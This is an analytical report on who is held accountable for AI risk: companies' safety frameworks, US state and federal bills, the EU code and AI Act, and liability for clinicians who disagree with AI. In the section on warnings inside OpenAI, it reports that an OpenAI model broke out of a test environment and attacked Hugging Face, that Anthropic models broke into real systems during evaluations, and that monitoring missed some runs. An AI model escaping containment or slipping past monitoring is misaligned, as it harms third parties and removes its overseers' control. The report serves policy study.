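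Anthropic's approach to cybersecurity shows the same preference for explanation over fixed triggers. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber attacks as a possible danger without settling on a threshold, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but it had no cyber threshold that a model like Astra, whose hacking skill led OpenAI to pause work, could have crossed.

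### Promises that depend on competitors

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

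Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. Many situations fall under neither promise, such as when one careless rival is close behind, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing then too. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that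 it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and outsiders will find it even harder to show that it has broken a promise.

Other developers had already made their limits depend on rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Experts disagreed about the change, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to that of its competitors. Anthropic's own 2025 policy had said that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them.

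Stelling and colleagues warn that such rules could weaken standards across the industry, because each company's decision changes the baseline for the rest. Suppose every developer is willing to release a model that is up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases that each go up to this limit, the accepted risk is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1<sup>10</sup>), and no company has broken its rule. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check, partly to prevent this. The companies reply that a fixed limit puts any company that keeps it at a disadvantage. That is a good argument for a common limit, but until one exists, it also gives each company an excuse not to keep a fixed limit of its own.

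In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and argued that OpenAI still has to do its part even if society has to deal with much of the problem.

Google DeepMind and xAI gave less explanation for their changes. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 removed the number. In February 2025, xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. The final framework also changed many instances of "would" to "may". Stelling and colleagues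 caution that a company can strengthen its practices while simplifying its public documents. Unless the company gives a reason, though, outsiders can't tell whether it has done this or weakened its commitments.

### Astra and a standard written late

Since April 2025, OpenAI had required itself to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them at the time. When Astra arrived, the company had set a limit but had not agreed on how to respond to a model that reached it.

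| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
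| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra went on general release 27 days after the first announcement. Between those dates, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023.

OpenAI used the time to strengthen its protections. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company also restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. But the people who wanted to release the model decided what would count as safe enough after they had seen it, so they could have set the standard to fit the model. It is also debatable whether OpenAI halted development as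 its framework required, since smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls before the protections were finished.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Pressure to avoid delays had already affected OpenAI's testing. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had written to executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI took no extra precautions.

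*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from tests. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, 2026) reported that staff complaints about security began before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI told the Times that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

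According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, the employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. They said the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. So identifiable people were responsible for these decisions, even though the governance framework assigned responsibility for managing risk to two legal entities.

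The writer Gary Marcus argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI should replace its management, and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. Board liability would give directors a reason to ask about warnings. It would have less effect on an officer who signs only the final report, because the problem arose in testing, long before anyone had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. A signer would have needed to see the employees' emails and have the power to delay the tests.

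Anthropic had a similar failure even though it had such an officer. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.

### Whether the officer explains any of this

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer under every version of its policy. During that time, it adopted safeguards before it had proof of danger, doubled the interval between tests, and gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Because the role existed throughout, it can't by itself explain why the company was strict on one occasion and loose on another. OpenAI had no such officer, but it also acted before it had proof and made its limits depend on competitors.

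The officer may have affected how openly Anthropic changed its rules. In a later revision of their paper, Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of its February rewrite with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. A person whose job includes proposing changes and handling breaches has good reason to keep records, and better records were the clearest effect of the British regime for bankers. But a company that values openness might appoint an officer and explain its changes for that same reason, and OpenAI publishes change logs without having such an officer.

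Competition explains more of the pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, companies with different approval structures all adopted some version of the argument that their limits should depend on their rivals. One would expect this if each company feared falling behind, but also if signers were copying industry custom to protect themselves. The published policies are not enough to distinguish these motives, because a signer could sincerely believe the competitive argument and also benefit from it.

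Better evidence also explains some changes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that an early threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help was too low to justify its stronger protections, so it used the threshold to trigger further tests instead. But if companies had changed their limits only because they learned more, they should have found about as many too loose as too strict. They did add some thresholds, and Anthropic gave its trust new powers over outside review. Still, most of the changes that came just before a limit might have forced a company to act made such action less likely.

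A new California law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. But the changes at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 came before that law took effect, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance. The law has also led OpenAI to cover more. The governance framework it wrote to satisfy regulators includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk it had stopped tracking a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor it after release, so the law has not yet produced a firm limit.

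## What laws and proposals ask of named people at AI developers

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made senior executives at AI developers certify compliance much as chief executives certify accounts. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Every year, the developer would have had to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the harm the model could cause and the risk that the company's own safety plan would fail to prevent it. The signer also had to describe how they had checked compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and which outsiders they had relied on, so an executive who had only collected assurances from subordinates would have had to disclose that.

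An earlier version of the bill required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which is punishable by up to four years in prison in California. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and the remaining fines fell on the developer. Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so even the earlier version would not have punished a careless signer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. Nobody signed one of these statements, so there is no record of how officers would have behaved.

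### Three state laws that fine the company

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and does not require an officer's signature. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, and its commitments then become legally binding, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff. A developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.

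The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large developer to give the state three named contacts. The first is responsible for receiving the government's questions, but the act does not make that person answerable for the company's decisions, so a press officer could fill the role.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the lead auditor, who comes from outside the company, must sign to certify the results of the yearly audit, but nobody at the developer has to sign. The audit report must also assess how the developer has designated and empowered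 the senior staff who carry out its framework, so an auditor could criticise a company for appointing a safety officer who has no power to stop a release.

| Law | Named people | Maximum fine | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation | Developer |
| New York, RAISE | Three contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Lead auditor, who signs the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Developer |

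The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An executive who owned 1% of that company would in effect lose $10,000.

### When a false statement breaks the law

All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. In each state, a company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

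Because the defence has two parts, a state does not have to prove bad faith. Suppose an executive reports that her company ran all ten of its planned tests for hacking skill, when the team skipped two. She believed the report was true but did not check. Her good faith meets only one part of the defence. If a reasonable company would have checked, the statement breaks the law and the company may have to pay.

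This gives the company a reason to check before it publishes. The US law on certifying financial accounts gives signers a weaker reason to check, because it punishes only those who knew of the problem, though they can go to prison. The executive who reports on AI tests risks only her employer's money and perhaps her job.

The defence covers only statements. If a company promises to run a test by 1 March and misses the date despite acting in good faith, it has failed to comply with its framework, and none of the three laws has a good-faith exception for that.

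### Named responsibilities in the European code

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice goes further into how a company should divide responsibility. Under Commitment 8, a developer that signs the code must define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the organisation. It can meet this requirement by assigning four roles:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
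- Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, own that risk.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development.
- Somebody such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works.

This arrangement separates the person who takes a risk from the person who challenges it. It also prevents the head of research from treating safety as another department's responsibility. But the code doesn't require anyone to sign a threshold, and it lets companies fit the roles to their own structure.

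The commitment also requires signatories to give risk staff enough resources, keep them independent, let employees challenge decisions about risk, and give staff incentives to estimate risk correctly, as Kodama and Chen summarise. An incentive to estimate correctly is better than one simply to avoid accidents, because it counts false alarms as well as misses. However, the accuracy of the estimates would be hard to measure, since severe accidents are rare.

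The code is voluntary, so departing from it is not an offence in itself. A signatory that does so can no longer rely on the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act and has to show this by other means. Meta already has to do so because it declined to sign. Companies that don't follow the code may have to explain how their own measures compare with it, and can expect more requests for information.

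Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, none of which the head of research would owe. A fine that large could get a board's attention in a way that California's $1 million penalty might not.

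### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, members of Congress from both parties published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A narrower bill drawn from it followed in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

The narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not require any officer of a developer to sign or certify anything. It calls for three contacts, as New York's law does. Like the Illinois law, it also requires an outside auditor to sign a yearly report and assess whether senior staff have real power.

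Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, a partner at the organisation would certify that its report was accurate and complete and that the organisation had no conflict of interest. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough, whereas the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

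The bill would protect the verification organisation from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Its main risk would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had ignored it. A cautious verifier would therefore have a reason to recommend every correction it could think of. But because the developer chooses and pays the verifier, it would also have a reason to be lenient.

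A developer that broke the bill's ordinary rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. Over a year, that could reach $365 million, or about 22% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier.

Individuals could face punishment only under the section on emergencies. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years and pay a fine of up to $1 million. A civil penalty of up to $10 million a day would apply to the developer and to any other person who knew of the order and acted with the developer to violate it. As written, this could include a manager who kept the model running.

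An executive could hardly violate such an order by accident, so the threat of prison should not make careful people defensive in their everyday work. The threat would also have little influence on where a company sets its thresholds, because it would apply only after the government had found an emergency.

The bill would also change what counts as a false statement. In the report that accompanies a new model, a developer would break the law only if it knowingly made an inaccurate statement or gave a false impression. The executive who never asked about the two skipped tests might then be safe, unless a court decided that the company knew what its testers knew. The bill is stricter about the report that the largest developers send the government after an outside assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report is a violation, and the bill does not mention whether the developer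 must have known about it.

The bill would prevent states from enforcing their own rules on these subjects. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If the bill passed, a rule against knowingly false statements would largely replace one that also covers careless ones, although states could keep their general laws against deceiving consumers.

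### Where the federal proposals stand

Congress had not passed any of this by the autumn. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, one member wanted a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends in early January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

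Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The phrase "reasonable steps" resembles the British test for senior bankers, but this duty would fall on companies. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, introduced a bill around the start of October that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

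The White House has taken a voluntary approach. At the end of September, leaders of several large AI companies signed the Joint Commitment there, promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. The accord has no penalty for breaking it. By Bovens's test, the leaders who signed would be accountable only if somebody had the standing to question them about their promises. But a company that publicly claimed to be keeping those promises when it wasn't might break the state laws against misleading statements about risk.

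### The case for making executives liable

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that AI executives can make billions from a risky decision while risking nothing personally. He adds that corporate fines are often a small fraction of turnover, so a company can treat them as a cost of doing business. The figures for the state laws support this point.

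He also says that being personally responsible for his supplements changed how he worked. He had a checklist of what to test, but personal exposure made him worry about what was not on it. It also gave him a reason to make sure he heard about problems early, and to say no when money was at stake. If executives generally respond like this, liability would encourage the unmeasured work that, in Holmström and Milgrom's model, ordinary incentives tend to crowd out. But this is one founder's account of his own conduct, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. His argument is somewhat more persuasive because liability could cost companies he partly owns money.

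Tsetis would punish executives who knowingly release a seriously risky system, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems, but he would not punish them for every failure. He doesn't say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

American food and drug law can be harsher than that. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to break the law, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to do so. The trial court fined Park only $250.

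*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a milder form of personal accountability at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. Unicorn files its safety framework with a federal regulator and names its Chief Safety Officer as the person accountable for carrying it out. Unicorn's own tests later place a new model just below a cyber threshold, but government testers find that the model has crossed it. The regulator writes to the officer, who has seven days to respond, and Unicorn stops using the model internally while it fixes the problem.

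The officer in this scenario faces pressure from examiners rather than a fine or prison. The examiners work at the company every day and know, for example, when a six-week evaluation has shrunk to two weeks. Their scrutiny resembles the informed questioning that Lerner and Tetlock found useful. The regulator also checks the framework against minimum standards before accepting it, so the officer cannot write a threshold that is impossible to breach. The scenario is fictional, including how everyone in it behaves.

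### Objections to personal liability

Many people worry that liability would stifle innovation. The medical evidence gives this some support, since it suggests that people avoid hard cases when a bad outcome would count against them. An AI executive who could go to prison for a harmful release, but would lose little by withholding a useful model, has a similar reason to be too strict. Tsetis replies that accountability earned his company the trust it needed to grow, which may be true of supplements without applying to AI.

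As with certified accounts, liability that depends on knowledge can give executives a reason to avoid learning about risks. An executive who can be punished for releasing a system after a warning might discourage people from putting warnings in writing. Tsetis partly addresses this by extending liability to leaders who underfund their safety teams. A court would then have to decide how much funding was enough, and an executive who couldn't predict its decision might spend money on whatever would look best in the written record.

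A law that requires a named safety officer may also hold the wrong person liable, because a company could appoint someone with little influence and let others keep making the decisions. At OpenAI, employees said that the president and the security chief made many of the daily decisions about security. The defence in *Park* would protect a powerless officer from conviction, but it would not by itself identify who had the power. Rules would work better if they made people liable based on their power to stop a release rather than their job title.

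Criminal liability also depends on prosecutors. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, Baker (2026) argues that existing laws could deal with the damage AI causes. But he expects the present Justice Department to use threats of prosecution to extract payment from companies, not to protect the public. If he is right, political connections would protect an executive better than careful testing would. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that people take less care when blame does not depend on their conduct. Baker wants enforcement to come from outside the federal government, though state prosecutors could have political motives too.

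### How a rule against misleading can reward vague promises

State laws fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but they let the developer decide much of what to promise in it. The developer can therefore avoid a fine by improving its conduct or by promising less.

Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months, and each test has a 10% chance of being late. The chance of at least one late test in a year is

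1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 34%.

If California fined the developer the maximum of $1 million for every late test, the developer would expect to pay $400,000 a year. Hiring more testers for $2 million a year would cut the chance of lateness to 1%, but would cost more than it saved in fines. The developer could instead promise to test "regularly" and expect to pay nothing, although its models would be no safer. Real fines depend on severity, and a state might ignore a short delay, but the company's lawyers would still prefer the vaguer wording.

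Vague statements are also harder to prove false. "We ran all 40 tests" is either true or false, while "we test our models thoroughly" could describe almost any amount of testing. In investor lawsuits, American courts often dismiss general statements as puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. A court might treat general claims about AI safety the same way.

A duty on a named officer could make this worse. If she helped to write her company's framework and had to certify every year that the company had followed it, she would have a personal reason to make its promises easy to keep. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care regardless of what they had written in their own plans. A company that followed a weak plan could still have broken the law, and its officer would have signed off on the breach.

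The newer state laws offer some protection against empty frameworks. All three require a large developer's framework to cover its thresholds, and New York requires the developer to describe them "in detail". In New York and Illinois, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes loosening a limit more embarrassing but doesn't forbid it, and a framework that is vague from the start needs no such justification. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed legal threshold might be out of date within months, but the more flexible approach lets companies write the limits they must obey.

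The FRONTIER Act would narrow that freedom. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an outside verifier would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. Under those rules, a company that promised only to test "regularly" might keep its promise and still fail the assessment.

It is too early to say how much the threat of a fine has weakened companies' promises. Some companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have separate voluntary and legal documents. If one of them consistently wrote "will" in the voluntary document and "may" in the legal one, that would be good evidence that the law was making the company's promises vaguer.

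## Named overseers at organisations that deploy AI

The laws described so far mostly concern companies that build AI models. At a hospital, bank or insurer that buys one, the signer usually answers for a system that somebody else designed and tested. The developer may also have chosen the alert level before delivery. The signer can accept this default without knowing why it was chosen, and will still be on record as having approved it.

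### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for a failure they could only partly control. This person is usually the nearest operator, not a designer or manager. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone absorbs blame and protects the technology.

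Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

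American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical report mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to aviation rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot flies it most of the time. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly, and they lose skills they seldom use.

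In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking in autonomous mode. The local police chief nonetheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

One objection is that operators sometimes deserve much of the blame. The Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover from the stall, though French investigators also listed equipment and training among the causes of the crash. The Uber driver may have been watching a television show. Elish acknowledges the operators' mistakes, but her concept doesn't provide a way to work out how much blame fits a given degree of control. Her evidence comes mainly from press coverage and official reports, and she does not examine legal liability.

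The person closest to an accident does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The operators also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless a patient complained of pain.

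The idea is most useful as a warning about whom to name as an overseer. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by using the turn signal. This would have made drivers answerable for the decision without giving them any new information about whether the car's software had judged the gap correctly. A hospital would put an overseer in much the same position if it required them to approve an AI tool but did not let them change its alert level or the number of nurses who respond to its alerts.

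### Laws that name an overseer

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the standalone systems include AI used in hiring and credit assessment, and the built-in systems include AI in medical devices.

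The article does not require the overseer to sign anything or choose a threshold. An organisation that breaks its duties faces the same maximum fine as a developer of general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The overseer's personal risk comes from other sources, such as their employer, their profession or a court.

"Authority" matters most for sign-off and is the easiest requirement to satisfy on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume it proves human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the overseer could switch the system off outside working hours.

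The duty to follow instructions also favours the developer's default. If the instructions specify an alert level of 50, an overseer who changes it to 70 may have to explain why, even if 70 is better for her patients. Under Article 25, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties. Changing a setting that the developer designed to be adjustable should not count as a substantial modification, but a cautious legal department might still advise against it.

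In England, developers of health software and the organisations that adopt it must already each appoint a named clinical safety officer. Standard DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to adopters, as NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains. The officer must be a registered clinician and so, like an engineer with a seal, has a professional registration to lose. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer evaluates the evidence that the organisation has reduced or accepted each clinical risk, and reviews or writes the safety case and hazard log. The officer mostly vouches for this evidence, though deciding that a remaining risk is acceptable comes close to setting a limit.

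Roy-Highley and colleagues concluded in 2026 that NHS organisations in England were systematically failing to comply with the standards, the BMJ Group reports. Their survey lacked the detail that interviews would have provided, and it left out general practice and social care. They recommend combining central assessment with local risk management. This would suit AI tools, because one expert team could examine a model for the whole country, and each hospital's officer could judge whether its wards had enough staff to use it safely.

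NHS England consulted on revising both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its questions included whether to adopt different standards altogether and whether the present ones should apply to medical devices, according to HTN.

British financial regulators have taken a third approach by applying their existing regime for senior managers to AI. A bank's head of operations answers for its technology, including any AI, and must take reasonable steps to control it. Since May 2024, the PRA has also expected banks that calculate capital with their own models to name a senior manager responsible for model risk. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance the regulator expects from senior managers when AI could harm customers.

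The committee identified a real difficulty. Like TSB's former chief information officer, a manager who buys an AI model relies on a supplier's assurances, which may be even harder to check than those TSB received. Without guidance, a manager can't tell whether a month of local testing would be enough, and so might collect more documents or avoid AI tools that would have helped customers.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

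An overseer's decisions may also depend on how a court would treat someone who overruled the AI. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain scan.

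| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but was much more likely to lose the case if the AI had been right. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that never makes errors. He reports that participants who learned the AI's error rates were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

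A second experiment by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked. Of 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 75% sided with the patient. Of 140 who read that the radiologist had first examined the scan without AI and then looked again, 53% did. A first reading without AI takes extra time but produces a judgment that the AI hasn't influenced. AJMC (2026) points out that the study did not test whether this first reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

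Written scenarios leave out much of a real trial, such as opposing experts and discussion among jurors. In many countries, including England, no jury would hear such a case. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) included 248 German doctors in their study, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They also surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults.

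Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. These are the averages for the American adults.

| | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
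| Doctor gave a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

American participants rated a decision 0.42 points higher when AI supported it, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.29 points higher when the dose was standard. They thus gave a little more weight to agreement with AI than to medical custom. German doctors rated a colleague who gave the standard dose on AI's advice at 6.03, and one who rejected that advice at 5.31. The differences are small, and even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of 4. But the German results suggest that medical training does not remove the penalty for disagreeing with AI.

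This penalty affects the doctor and the hospital differently. A radiologist can avoid it by following up every finding that AI flags, but the tool's alert level then becomes the radiologist's threshold. If the developer set that level low, more healthy patients will have unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, similarly warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the consequences when radiologists are afraid to disagree with AI.

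A hospital's lawyers might instead prefer fewer alerts. Take a bleed that the radiologist would miss without help. If the tool stays silent, the patient sues and wins half the time. If the tool flags it, the radiologist catches the bleed with probability *c*, and otherwise the patient sues and wins 75% of the time. The alert lowers the hospital's risk of losing a lawsuit only if

0.75 × (1 − c) < 0.5,

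which requires *c* to be more than one in three. If staff are so used to false alarms that they act on only one correct alert in five, the risk with an alert is 60%. The hospital would then be legally safer if the tool had said nothing, although one patient in five would be worse off. This calculation treats the mock jurors' answers as real verdicts, so the exact cut-off is only a rough guide.

A doctor may also follow AI out of trust. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI. When AI wrongly reported that an X-ray was clear, they missed between 21% and 33%. Wrong alerts raised their false-alarm rate from 51% to more than 80%. The 51% rate without AI suggests that the test was unlike routine work, but changes this large make it hard to regard a human overseer as an independent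 check.

### Setting the alert level on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that scores every inpatient's risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 100 each day. When a score reaches the alert level, a nurse should examine the patient. The developer has set the level at 50, and the hospital's clinical safety officer must sign off on whatever level the hospital uses.

In this invented example, 100 patients deteriorate each month. Nurses can review 20 alerts a day and take them in the order they arrive, so any beyond the first 20 go unanswered. The number of alerts varies randomly from day to day, following the Poisson distribution used earlier for the insurer's incidents.

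| Alert level | Average alerts a day | Deteriorating patients flagged | Alerts ignored a month | Deteriorating patients a nurse reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 93 | 2,400 | 19 |
| 50 (default) | 40 | 80 | 600 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 65 | 53 | 59 |
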